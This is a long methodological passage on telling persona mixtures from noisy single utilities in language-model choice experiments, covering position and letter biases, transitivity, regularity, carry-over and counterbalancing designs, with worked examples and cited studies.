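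The table shows how often four choosers pick a dominated option. For the two random-utility choosers, the utilities differ by 2.94.

| Chooser | Dominated option first | Dominated option second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random preference | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random preference, 10% tremble to the first slot | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Random utility | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Random utility, lean of 2 to the first slot | 28% | 0.7% | 14% |

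An experimenter who shuffles the order and looks only at the average can't tell the second chooser from the third. Splitting the answers by order separates them, because the tremble produces dominated choices in only one order.

The bottom row shows the opposite mistake. If the script always lists the dominated option second, this chooser picks it in only about one answer in 140. A run of 100 answers then has a roughly even chance of containing no dominated choices, which would look like random preference. Averaging over the two orders also misleads here, because it gives nearly three times the true rate of 5%.

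The test pairs that best separate the two models are also the most exposed to position effects. At the average strength of preference for Buchanan and Foster's dominating portfolios, random utility predicts only about one dominated choice in 450 answers, so a few hundred answers without one would be weak evidence for either model. A pair such as $5.00 against $4.95 is more informative, because random utility predicts a nearly even split while random preference still predicts no dominated choices. But close pairs are also the ones in which position most often decides the answer.

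The assumption that every preference respects dominance also needs checking. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, asked people to choose between two gambles. The first gave a 5% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $91 and a 92% chance of $99. The second gave a 2% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $8 and a 95% chance of $99. Most people chose the first, although the second dominates it. Neither random preferences that respect dominance nor noise around a utility that respects it can explain why a majority chose the dominated gamble. A test of the two models should therefore use gambles where the dominance is obvious.

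### Transitivity

With Gumbel noise, log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. If a beats b and b beats c, each with log-odds of 1, then a must beat c with log-odds of 2. The three choice rates are then 73%, 73% and 88%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only that the last rate be at least 73%.

Random preference requires only the triangle condition. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, illustrates the difference with an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. Four kinds of people with fixed tastes could produce the observed rates:

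- KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks: 58%
- fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's: 23%
- fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat: 16%
- KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's: 3%

Si gives two more patterns that show where this explanation fails. The table also lists each pattern's triangle sum, which is the rate of choosing a over b, plus the rate of choosing b over c, plus the rate of choosing c over a.

| a over b, b over c, a over c | Strong stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum | Could be random preference? |
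|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 | Fails | 1.81 | Yes |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | Fails | 2.00 | Yes, just |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | Fails | 2.20 | No |

The middle row comes from three equal groups with the orderings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The bottom row needs another explanation, such as a single ranking in which a and c are unusually hard to compare. Whenever strong stochastic transitivity fails, this kind of difficulty is an alternative explanation to mixed preferences. Si compared the two explanations on pooled data from the snack experiment and an experiment on the similarity of images. In both, mixed preferences alone accounted for more of the real data than difficulty alone, while also ruling out more randomly generated data. But pooling answers from many people almost guarantees a mixture, so this result doesn't show that one person's answers are a mixture.

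#### The effect of listing order

Suppose a chooser has no preference among a, b and c but a lean of 2 towards the first-listed option. It picks the first option 88.1% of the time. If the experimenter asks about (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a), with each pair listed in that order, the three rates sum to 2.64. This breaks the triangle condition and so rejects both choice models.

If the experimenter lists the last pair as (a, c) instead, the same chooser appears to have a clean ranking, picking a over b, b over c and a over c, each 88.1% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity holds because the last rate equals the other two, and the triangle sum is 1.88. A script that loops through the items in alphabetical order lists every pair this way, so it can make an indifferent chooser appear to rank the items alphabetically.

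A position-driven tremble has a similar effect. When every pair appears in alphabetical order, the answers it sends to the first slot all agree with the ordering a, b, c, so they are indistinguishable from the answers of an additional persona with that ordering. When the pairs run in a circle (a before b, b before c, c before a), those answers agree with the cycle instead. A chooser that would otherwise split evenly on every pair then breaks the triangle condition once the tremble rate exceeds one third.

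Position can also hide a real failure of transitivity. If a language model's personas have the snack tastes above, and position determines 60% of its answers on KitKat against fruit snacks, listing KitKat first raises KitKat's rate in that pair from 61% to 84.4%. If the other two pairs have no position effect, the rates then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and look like a single noisy ranking.

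#### A false mixture that survives swapping

Asking each question in both orders removes the false ranking and the false cycle, because an indifferent chooser with a constant lean then averages 50% on every pair. It doesn't protect against a lean that varies between pairs.

Suppose a chooser has fixed utilities of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Position has no effect when it chooses between a and b or between b and c, but when it chooses between a and c it has a lean of 4 towards the first slot.

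| Pair | True log-odds | Lean | Better option first | Better option second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| b over c | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| a over c | 2 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.558 |

Without the lean, a would beat c 88.1% of the time. The averaged rate of 55.8% falls well below the 73.1% that strong stochastic transitivity requires. The triangle sum is 1.90, so random preference remains possible. An experimenter would conclude that the chooser has no single utility but could be a mixture of personas, and could even list their weights:

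- a, b, c: 46%
- b, c, a: 22%
- c, a, b: 22%
- a, c, b: 5%
- b, a, c: 5%

None of these personas exists, and collecting more data would only strengthen the false conclusion. With 200 answers per pair, split equally between the two orders, the shortfall of 0.173 is already more than three standard errors.

In this example, any lean above about 2.1 on the pair of a and c produces the same false sign, so it need not be as large as 4. If the three options are nearly equal in value, about 1.8 is enough. The largest difference in average lean between Buchanan and Foster's difficulty groups, 0.90, would be too small to create the false mixture, but the leans on individual pairs can differ by much more than the group averages do.

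#### Transitivity failures in language models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use failures of strong stochastic transitivity as evidence for several orderings inside one language model. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which US city had more residents and which isotope had the longer half-life. They presented each pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random identifiers instead of fixed letters.

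The test averaged, over every set of three items, how far the choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly every combination of model and task, this average was significantly larger than sampling error around a single ranking would produce. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

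To rule out presentation as the cause, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each wording and each listing order. The failures remained significant for every model and task. The two versions of the test have different weaknesses:

- When the data combine both orders equally, a constant lean can't break strong stochastic transitivity, because the averaged choice rate still rises with the difference in utility. A lean that varies between pairs can break it, as the example with a, b and c shows.
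- When the data come from one order only, even a constant lean can break it. Suppose a and b have utility 0, c has utility 1, and the lean towards the first option is 2. Listing the pairs as (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c) gives rates of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.73, and the last should be at least 0.88.

Together, the two tests make sampling error and a constant lean poor explanations of the failures. The failures could still come from a single ranking combined with a lean that differs from pair to pair.

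Other results in the same paper suggest that something besides mixed preferences contributes to the failures of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of noisy rankings to the same data and estimated how many rankings each of the 28 combinations of model and task required. In eight of them, the estimate was essentially one, yet strong stochastic transitivity failed there too. When OLMo 3 7B compared US cities by population, the estimate was almost five, although only one ranking is correct. Personas could hold different beliefs about city sizes, but inconsistent guessing or pair-specific position effects are at least as plausible.

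Order also had a large effect on moral choices in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026). Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

### Scaling down the winning chances

The signature for lotteries comes from reducing both options' chances of winning by the same factor. Suppose the original choice is between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both chances by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000.

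A persona that obeys expected utility theory prefers the sure amount if u($3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u($4,000), taking the utility of winning nothing as zero. Scaling the chances of winning multiplies both sides by one quarter, which doesn't change which is greater, so every persona makes the same choice in both problems. If 88% of draws favour the safer lottery before scaling, the share stays at 88% afterwards.

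In a random-utility model, scaling divides the difference in utility by four but leaves the noise unchanged. With Gumbel noise, log-odds of 2 in favor of the safer lottery become 0.5, so its choice rate falls from 88% to 62%.

Suppose the language model has random expected-utility preferences, and that position has no effect on the original pair but decides 60% of answers in the scaled-down pair. Averaged over both orders, the safer lottery's rate is 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.652. Random utility would predict almost the same rate, 0.66, if the experimenter had divided the winning chances by three. The experimenter can tell the two causes apart only by looking at each order separately. If the answers decided by position all go to the first slot, the safer lottery wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. Random utility without a presentation effect predicts the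 same rate in both orders.

Position may well matter more in the scaled-down pair, because the lotteries there are closer in value and Buchanan and Foster's models relied on position most when the options were close.

A lean can also hide the signature. If the safer lottery always comes first, and a random-utility chooser has a lean of 1.5 towards the first option in the scaled-down pair only, the lean raises its log-odds of choosing the safer lottery in that pair from 0.5 back to 2. It then chooses the safer lottery 88% of the time in both pairs, as random expected-utility preferences would predict.

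#### The size of position effects

A tremble rate of 60% is high for current models on questions with right answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four slots of MMLU multiple-choice questions and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. When the prompt included five solved examples and the model answered directly, the gap was 56.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

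These gaps give a lower limit on the tremble rate, provided the rate is the same whichever slot holds the correct answer. The gap equals the tremble rate if every tremble selects the same slot, and is smaller if trembles are spread over several slots. The tremble rate would therefore be at least 57% for Qwen3-1.7B and at least 2% for GPT-5.2.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models. Without solved examples in the prompt, the gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4 and stayed at 3.6 in GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues describe models trained to reason at length as almost immune, although the published comparison covers only two DeepSeek models. The gap also varied with language, and GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning.

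In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, by contrast, reasoning increased the lean. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Reasoning can lead a model to the correct answer to an exam question wherever that answer is listed, but a choice between two acceptable portfolios has no correct answer. So small gaps on MMLU, though encouraging for frontier models, don't show that position effects are small on questions of preference.

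#### Evidence from people

People often fail the prediction in a way that fits neither model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish a weak test of whether the two choice rates are equal from a strong test of whether the majority choice is the same. A random-utility model whose fixed utility obeys expected utility theory still fails the weak test, because noise pulls the second rate towards one half. It passes the strong test, because noise doesn't carry the rate past one half. Random expected-utility preferences pass both.

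Echenique and Tserenjigmid found that 41% of 143 experiments failed the strong test in the classic direction, where a majority chose the safer option in the original pair and a majority chose the riskier one in the scaled-down pair. Another 7% failed in the reverse direction. In data from McGranaghan and colleagues, who used a wider range of amounts and probabilities, 10% failed in each direction. People therefore do show the effect, but it depends heavily on which lotteries the experimenter selects.

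Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, reached a similar conclusion about individuals. They tested the independence axiom, the part of expected utility theory that makes scaling irrelevant. Most participants departed from the axiom in ways that random noise around a theory containing it couldn't explain.

A reversal of the majority in a language model's answers would likewise suggest that expected utility is the wrong starting point for both models, but presentation can also produce a false reversal. In the tremble example above, listing the safer lottery second in the scaled-down pair reduces its rate to 35%, so the majority appears to reverse. If both orders appear equally often, a tremble of this kind only mixes the true rate with an even split, so it can't reverse a majority and cause a false failure of the strong test. But that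 test can't separate random preference from random utility, because both pass it.

The random-utility prediction also depends on the noise staying the same size when the chances of winning fall. Butler, Isoni and Loomes's *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (2012) tested a related assumption with 138 students. The students compared both a fairly safe bet (a 90% or 65% chance of £10) and a long shot (a 25% chance of £40) with the same two series of alternatives: sure amounts from £4 to £10, and gambles with a 10% to 25% chance of £60. Each choice came up at least three times.

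A bet has more noise around it if its choice rate falls more slowly as the alternative improves. The long shot appeared noisier when compared with the sure amounts, while the safe bet appeared noisier when compared with the gambles for £60. Independent noise attached to each bet can't produce both results, but randomly varying attitudes to risk can, as can a model in which the amount of noise depends on the pair. If noise in a language model shrank in proportion to the chances of winning, a fixed utility would give the same choice rates before and after scaling, and the signature would disappear without any presentation effect.

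### Regularity

Regularity requires that adding an option to a menu never raise the choice probability of an option already there. In a random-preference model, an option is chosen only on draws that rank it above everything else on the menu. Adding another option can remove some of those draws but can't add any. The same applies to random utility, so a failure of regularity is evidence against the whole random-ordering family, which includes both models.

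People do violate regularity. In experiments on the attraction effect, adding an option that x dominates makes people more likely to choose x. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) cites such experiments from Huber and colleagues (1982) onwards.

A position-driven tremble can produce a similar failure in a language model whose preferences obey regularity. Suppose no persona ever prefers option x and the options are listed in random order. Then x is chosen only through trembles, and its share of the answers is t/n for a tremble rate t and a menu of n options. If t is 0.2 with two options and 0.6 with three, adding the third option raises the share of x from 0.2/2 = 0.1 to 0.6/3 = 0.2. This violates regularity even though the personas' preferences have not changed.

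Position effects can raise the share of an option x only if they grow quickly as options are added. Going from two options to three, the tremble rate must rise by more than half, because trembles are now split among three options instead of two. Option x must also be unpopular. With the same two tremble rates, and assuming that the new option doesn't change how often personas prefer x, its share rises only if they prefer it less than 25% of the time. In the attraction effect, the option that gains is the one that dominates the new option. An unexpected gain by options that are almost never chosen on their merits suggests a position effect.

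A fixed order makes the failure much larger. If x always comes first and all the trembling answers go to the first slot, x's share rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

A position effect can also hide a real attraction effect. Suppose that adding a dominated option raises the true preference for x from 50% to 58%, and that a constant 20% of answers go to the first slot regardless of preference. With two options in a balanced order, the model chooses x 50% of the time. If the new option then takes the first slot in every menu of three, the share of x falls to 0.8 × 0.58, or 46%, and the attraction effect no longer appears in the data.

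#### Position effects in longer lists

Recent evidence suggests that position effects grow with the length of the list. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families lists of 5 to 160 candidate answers. Each list had one correct answer, which was equally likely to be in any position. As the lists grew, the models increasingly chose candidates near the beginning.

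In a medical diagnosis task with 160 candidates, three models chose from the first fifth of the list in between 46% and 81% of their answers. Without a position effect, they would have done so about 20% of the time. If trembling answers all go to the first fifth and the rest are spread evenly over the whole list, these figures correspond to tremble rates of roughly 0.33 to 0.76.

Lin and colleagues ran two controls. First, they reversed the numbering so that early candidates had high numbers. The models still favoured early candidates, so the effect comes mainly from position rather than from a preference for low numbers. Second, they added irrelevant text to the prompt without adding candidates. This did not reproduce the decline in accuracy that came with more candidates, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain that decline.

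Stronger models also lost accuracy on longer lists, but much more slowly. On the diagnosis task, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.5% with 5 candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. The accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a small model, fell from 85.0% to 9.0% by 160 candidates. A model can answer incorrectly for reasons other than position, so these losses don't measure the tremble directly.

The results support the premise that the tremble rate can rise with the number of options, but they do not demonstrate a failure of regularity. The tasks have correct answers, and the smallest menu has five candidates, whereas preference experiments usually add a third option to a pair. Very long lists are also unlikely to produce a failure when the order is random. In a list of 160, an evenly shared tremble gives each option at most 1/160 of the answers. That would exceed the option's share in a list of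 five only if the tremble rate with five candidates were below about 3%. A jump in the tremble rate from two options to three is a more likely cause of failure, and an experimenter can check for one with menus of two and three identical options.

#### Changes in the odds

Adding an option can also help distinguish the two models even when regularity holds. A new option leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged in a random-utility model with Gumbel noise, but it can change them in a random-preference model, as when adding the bug reduced the summary's share to zero in the opening section's example.

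*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) ran this test on the commercial model JEV. Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original answers. An added option that resembled the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer. When the new option came last, this moved the log-odds towards the correct answer by 0.099. In a task about banking messages, adding a paraphrase of an existing answer changed the top choice in 15% of cases, compared with 5% to 6% for the other additions.

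A mixture of personas would produce this pattern, because the personas that favour an answer would split between it and its near-copy while the others kept their choices. But the size of the shift depended on the new option's position in the list. For similar options, placing the new one last made the shift look smaller than it would be in an arbitrary order.

Position alone can also move the odds. Suppose a random-utility chooser prefers a to b by 3 to 1, and a third option as good as b joins the menu. Without trembles, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the odds between a and b stay at 3 to 1. Now suppose the chooser sometimes trembles and picks by position instead, with probability 0.2 when there are two options and 0.6 when there are three. If the order is random, a and b get 70% and 30% of choices in the pair, but 44% and 28% in the larger menu. The odds of a over b fall from 2.3 to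 1.6, although the chooser's utility is fixed.

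## Telling a persona mixture from a shared lean towards one letter

A persona that lasts a whole conversation makes answers to different questions correlated, while fixed utilities with fresh noise for each answer do not. For example, a bold persona takes the risky option in both an investment question and a travel question, and a cautious one takes the safe option in both. Correlation across answers is therefore the most direct sign of a persona mixture, but a lean towards one letter or the influence of an earlier answer on a later one can also produce it.

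Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which the model picks the risky option in two questions, and p₁₂ the share of conversations in which it picks both. The correlation is

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose half the conversations come from a bold persona that takes the risky option 90% of the time, and half from a cautious one that takes it 10% of the time. Overall, the risky option is then taken 50% of the time on each question and on both questions in 41% of conversations, so r is 0.64. A random-utility chooser with the same 50% rates takes both risky options in 25% of conversations, so r is 0.

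### One context for all the answers

The answers have to come from one context, a single text that the language model continues. If each query gets a new persona, answers from separate queries are uncorrelated even though the mixture is real.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, show what separate queries can establish. They had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how masculine a word is, with five ratings per word. They then split the variation in 74.9 million ratings into four parts:

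- the consensus about each word across models
- each model's response bias, meaning its general tendency to rate high or low
- each model's own reaction to particular words, which they call idiosyncrasy
- noise between repetitions

Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its gender association. In data simulated without any idiosyncrasy, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% to it. A model's idiosyncrasies on 13 scales also explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of its idiosyncrasy on the remaining scale as other models' idiosyncrasies did. Some of the 16.9% could still come from a tendency to use the ends of the scale, which subtracting a constant bias doesn't remove.

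This analysis separates ten models from one another, but not personas within one model. If a model changed persona between queries, the analysis would count the change as noise. Kriegmair and Wulff also knew which model gave each rating, whereas an experimenter has to infer a hidden persona from correlations between answers, which a lean towards one letter can also produce.

### Swapping both questions together

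Suppose a language model has no personas and no preference between risky and safe options, but picks the letter A 80% of the time whatever the content. The experimenter knows that letters matter, so the script decides at random for each conversation whether to swap them. It applies the same choice to both questions to keep each prompt uniform.

The model picks both risky options in 64% of conversations (0.8²) when both are labelled A, and in 4% (0.2²) when both are labelled B. In the pooled data, it picks both in 34% of conversations, compared with the 25% expected if the two choices were independent, which gives a correlation of 0.36. This looks like a mixture of bold and cautious personas, but the "bold" conversations are mostly those in which the risky options were labelled A.

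Counterbalancing each question doesn't prevent the artefact. Each risky option is labelled A in half the conversations, and the model chooses it 50% of the time, so neither question looks biased on its own. Adding more questions with the same swap only makes the false personas more convincing, because every pair of questions shows the same correlation. A model that picks A with probability a produces a correlation of (2a − 1)². When a is 0.9, the correlation is 0.64, the same as for the real bold and cautious personas above.

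If the script always gives the two risky options opposite letters, the model picks both risky options in only 16% of conversations, and the correlation is −0.36. An experimenter might conclude that some personas are bold with money and cautious about travel, and that others are the reverse. If the script assigns letters to each question independently, half the conversations have matching letters and half have opposite ones, so the two distortions cancel and the correlation averages zero.

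#### A lean that differs between conversations

A lean towards one letter can create a correlation among conversations with identical lettering only if the lean differs between conversations. For example, the model might pick A 80% of the time in half the conversations and B 80% of the time in the other half. This could happen if the experimenter pools several prompt wordings, or if the model tends to repeat whichever letter it chose first.

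| Chooser | Both questions swapped together, pooled | Fixed lettering, risky options share a letter | Fixed lettering, risky options have different letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lean in every conversation | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean differs between conversations | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| Bold and cautious personas, no lean | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the pooled column, the three choosers differ only in the size of the correlation, but we can tell them apart using the other two columns. A preference for risk stays with the risky option when its letter changes, so the correlation keeps its sign, whereas a varying lean stays with the letter, so the sign flips.

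### Assigning letters question by question

The procedure follows from the table:

1. Assign letters to each question independently and record the assignment. Two questions have four lettering patterns.
2. Compute the correlation within each pattern, so that a constant lean drops out.
3. Average the correlations from the two patterns where the risky options share a letter, and separately from the two where they don't.
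4. Take the mean of those two averages as the evidence for personas. Half the difference between them estimates the correlation due to a varying lean.

With 100 conversations per pattern and choice rates near 50%, the standard error is about 0.10 for each correlation and about 0.05 for the overall mean. The swap can reverse letter and position together because the aim here is to remove the effects of both.

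Analyzing each lettering separately can change a result. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, pairs of survey questions in both orders and tested whether the two answers disagreed equally often in each order. Kang used two letterings for 13 pairs, with the second reversing the letters for both questions at once, and the test result depended on the lettering for four of those pairs. Comparing the two orders cancels the false correlation from a constant lean towards one letter, but an experimenter who searched the same pooled data for personas would still encounter that correlation.

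Reversing the letters does not remove every letter effect. Suppose the model chooses the risky option 90% of the time in both questions when it considers the content, but in half the conversations it ignores the content and always picks A. The four correlations then average 0.11, even without bold or cautious personas, because the model considers the content only in some conversations, and in those it tends to choose both risky options. The average falls to zero if the content-based preference in either question is evenly split, so at least one question in each pair should be close to evenly split.

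### Answers that influence later answers

Reversing letters doesn't address carry-over, the effect of an earlier answer on a later one. If every conversation starts with the same prompt and the first answer is a single letter, the conversations differ only in that letter when the second question arrives, so any correlation between the two answers must come from the letter's effect on the second answer.

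A persona could still be involved, because the model may treat a risky first answer as a sign that it is writing a bold character. But copying the first answer would produce the same correlation. The model can settle on a persona before the first answer only if it has already written something, such as a greeting or some reasoning.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured carry-over directly in 22 open-weight models. Each conversation contained two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong inserted Yes or No as the model's first answer and measured how the second answer changed, across 3,600 ordered pairs of questions. The inserted word moved the probability of a Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest.

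The direction of the effect also varied. An inserted Yes made a second Yes more likely in every pair for Qwen3-0.6B, but in only 19% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. Carry-over can therefore hide a persona mixture as well as imitate one. Some negative effects make sense, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where the effect was positive in 12% of pairs when the system prompt described a survey respondent and 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

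#### Asking in both orders

Reversing the order of the questions can reveal copying. In a stable persona mixture, each question has the same choice rate whether it comes first or second. Kang analyses a simple alternative in which the second answer repeats the first with probability r and is otherwise independent. If the risky rates are 50% and 80% when each question comes first, and r is 0.3, the 80% falls to 71% when that question comes second, while the 50% rises to 59%. If both rates were 50%, copying would create a correlation of 0.3 without changing either rate. The two questions should therefore have clearly different rates, such as ones near 50% and 80%.

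The rate at which the two answers disagree doesn't help here. Kang proves that this kind of copying leaves the rate the same in both orders, and in the example it is 35% in each.

Surveys of people show a similar shift. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure fell from 68% when he was asked about first to 60% when he was asked about second. In both orders, about 22% of respondents gave different answers for the two men. Copying could produce these figures, although Kang notes that research on many such surveys has rejected it as a general explanation for people's answers.

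#### Separating the answers after a shared opening

A stronger design gives the answers a common context but keeps them separate. The experimenter has the model write an opening passage, makes two copies of the conversation, and asks one question in each, so neither answer can affect the other. If the answers correlate across many different openings, the correlation has to come from the openings, where a persona would have formed. The opening should be a reply to an ordinary, unrelated request, because asking the model to introduce itself could create a persona that wouldn't otherwise appear.

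The experimenter can also keep both questions in one conversation and overwrite the first answer, as Armstrong did. If the second answer depends on the opening but not on the inserted answer, carry-over isn't the cause.

Reshuffling the letters between questions can't replace either design, because a model can carry over the content of an answer as well as its letter. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) relabelled and shuffled the options after a user had pressed a model towards a false answer. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model chose the false answer's old letter 22.8% of the time, close to the 22.4% expected by chance, but it chose the false answer itself 54.8% of the time. The pressure came from a user, so the result doesn't measure how strongly a model follows its own earlier answers. Carry-over of content can happen most easily when the same question is asked twice,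 which true-and-error models require to separate errors from preferences.

With an open-weight model, the experimenter could try to remove carry-over by changing the model's internal activations. Armstrong found that deleting a single direction from these activations left at most 17% of the effect. A gentler version preserved at least 90% of the answers to questions asked alone in 16 of 19 models, but only 60% to 78% in the other three. The method is also a poor control here, because a persona inferred from the first answer might depend on the same direction.

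Even correlations that pass these checks may not come from a shared inner state. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared language models' numerical self-ratings with probes, which estimate the same concepts from internal activations. In four of six pairs of concepts, the two self-ratings correlated with each other more strongly than the two probe estimates did, or with the opposite sign.

### Answers that hardly vary

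A correlation of zero is evidence against personas only if the answers vary enough to correlate. Kang counted a question pair as saturated when more than half of its measured probabilities were over 99% for one answer. By this measure, 17 of 18 pairs were saturated when the model answered directly, and 7 of 8 were when the prompt asked it to answer as a survey respondent. In Armstrong's tests of 19 instruction-tuned models, about two thirds of the second answers had a probability of at least 99% when the model was given the question alone.

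If a model gives the same answer to a question 99% of the time, 1,000 conversations contain about ten exceptions, too few to show whether they coincide with exceptions on other questions. For single-letter answers, Kang's method gives the full table of joint probabilities without sampling. It reads the probabilities for the first question, inserts each possible answer in turn, and reads the probabilities for the second. But a persona that appears in 1% of conversations still contributes very little to the correlation, so a pilot run should be used to select questions on which the model's answers already vary.

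### Checking the method with assigned personas

An experimenter can check whether the test detects persona mixtures by running it on a known one. A script assigns one persona in half the conversations and another in the rest, and the analysis does not use these assignments. If the test misses this mixture, its failure to find personas in the unprompted model is only weak evidence that there are none.

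The choice of questions matters because different personas agree about many things. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* randomised the order of each pair and compared personas' utilities over 6,000 tasks in Gemma-3-27B. The correlation between two personas' utilities ranged from −0.27 for the slacker and the evil persona to 0.51 for the mathematician and the strategist. The evil persona's correlation with the default Assistant was −0.146. These figures probably overstate how much personas differ in general, because the experimenters picked personas with distinct preferences from a larger set.

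If utilities are normally distributed and choices have no noise, two personas whose utilities have correlation ρ disagree on a random pair of tasks with probability arccos(ρ)/π. This probability is 33% for the mathematician and the strategist, and 59% for the slacker and the evil persona. A mixture of two personas creates a correlation between two questions only if the personas disagree on both, which happens for about one in nine random pairs of questions with the first two personas and one in three with the second two. The test is much more sensitive if it uses questions on which the assigned personas are known to disagree.

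The same study found that adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt barely changed the Assistant's utilities, which correlated at 0.975 with those from the unprompted model. A mixture of personas in stable proportions would also give stable average utilities, so this result doesn't show that the unprompted model has only one persona.

The check should use the same wording as the main experiment. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how the log-odds of answer A over B changed when they altered one attribute of a persona, such as its tolerance for risk. Since the question and letters are the same in both prompts, a constant lean towards one letter cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from the other. They studied 57 attributes in seven families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and fitted a pattern of how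 the strength of each attribute's effect changed between settings. After they reworded the prompts, the old pattern, even when rescaled, predicted answers to new questions significantly worse than a newly fitted one in all six families they tested. Changing only the worked examples or the persona's country often worsened the predictions less.

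## Counterbalancing: what it removes and what it leaves

Counterbalancing stops position and label effects from favouring one option on average, but the effects remain in individual answers. They usually pull the averaged choice rates towards 50%, and the right correction depends on whether position adds to an option's appeal (a lean) or sometimes decides the answer regardless of the options (a tremble). An average near 50% is also ambiguous, because indifference, a habit of answering A and a mix of two personas with opposite preferences can all produce it. Numbers below without a named source are invented for illustration.

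### Designs and their costs

The cost of a design depends mainly on how many presentations each menu needs.

| Design | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible order | 2 | 24 | 3,628,800 |
| Every option once in each position | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Every option once in each combination of position and letter | 4 | 16 | 100 |

A pair has only two orders, so using both only doubles the number of prompts. An experimenter can instead show each pair in one order and estimate the bias from the whole set of pairs. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which this works, in a model where every option has one score and each language model has a constant bias. Suppose the prompts list the pairs as (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c). Adding the log-odds of a over b to those of b over c, then subtracting those of a over c, cancels the scores and leaves the bias.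 But the scores cancel only if a single utility governs all three pairs, which is part of what the test is meant to decide. Showing every pair in both orders avoids that assumption.

#### Rotations and Latin squares

For longer menus, the simplest way to put every option in every position is to rotate the list: abcd, bcda, cdab, dabc. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, tested rotation on eleven open-weight models and two classification tasks with 20 options each. Reversing the list changed the top answer for 33% of items in each task. After averaging over all 20 rotations, the share fell to 14% in one task and 18% in the other. In a third task with only two options, it fell from 18% to zero, but this was guaranteed because a two-option list and its reverse have the same two rotations.

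Some of the remaining order effect may come from neighbouring options, which rotation hardly changes: b comes immediately after a in three of the four lists above. A balanced Latin square also uses four lists, but mixes the neighbours: abdc, bcad, cdba, dacb. Each option appears once in every position and once immediately after every other option. Such squares exist for any even number of options. Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them, so that the same options always produce the same prompts, but the fixed neighbours could still favour some options.

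To save computation, Zhang and colleagues also stop rotating once one option has a large enough lead. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the average number of rotations from 18 to 10.6 in one task and from 20 to 9.0 in another, and changed the final answer for less than 1% of items. The rule works when a system needs only the top answer, but it is a poor fit for testing choice models because it guarantees nothing about the probabilities and leaves positions unbalanced for the clearest choices.

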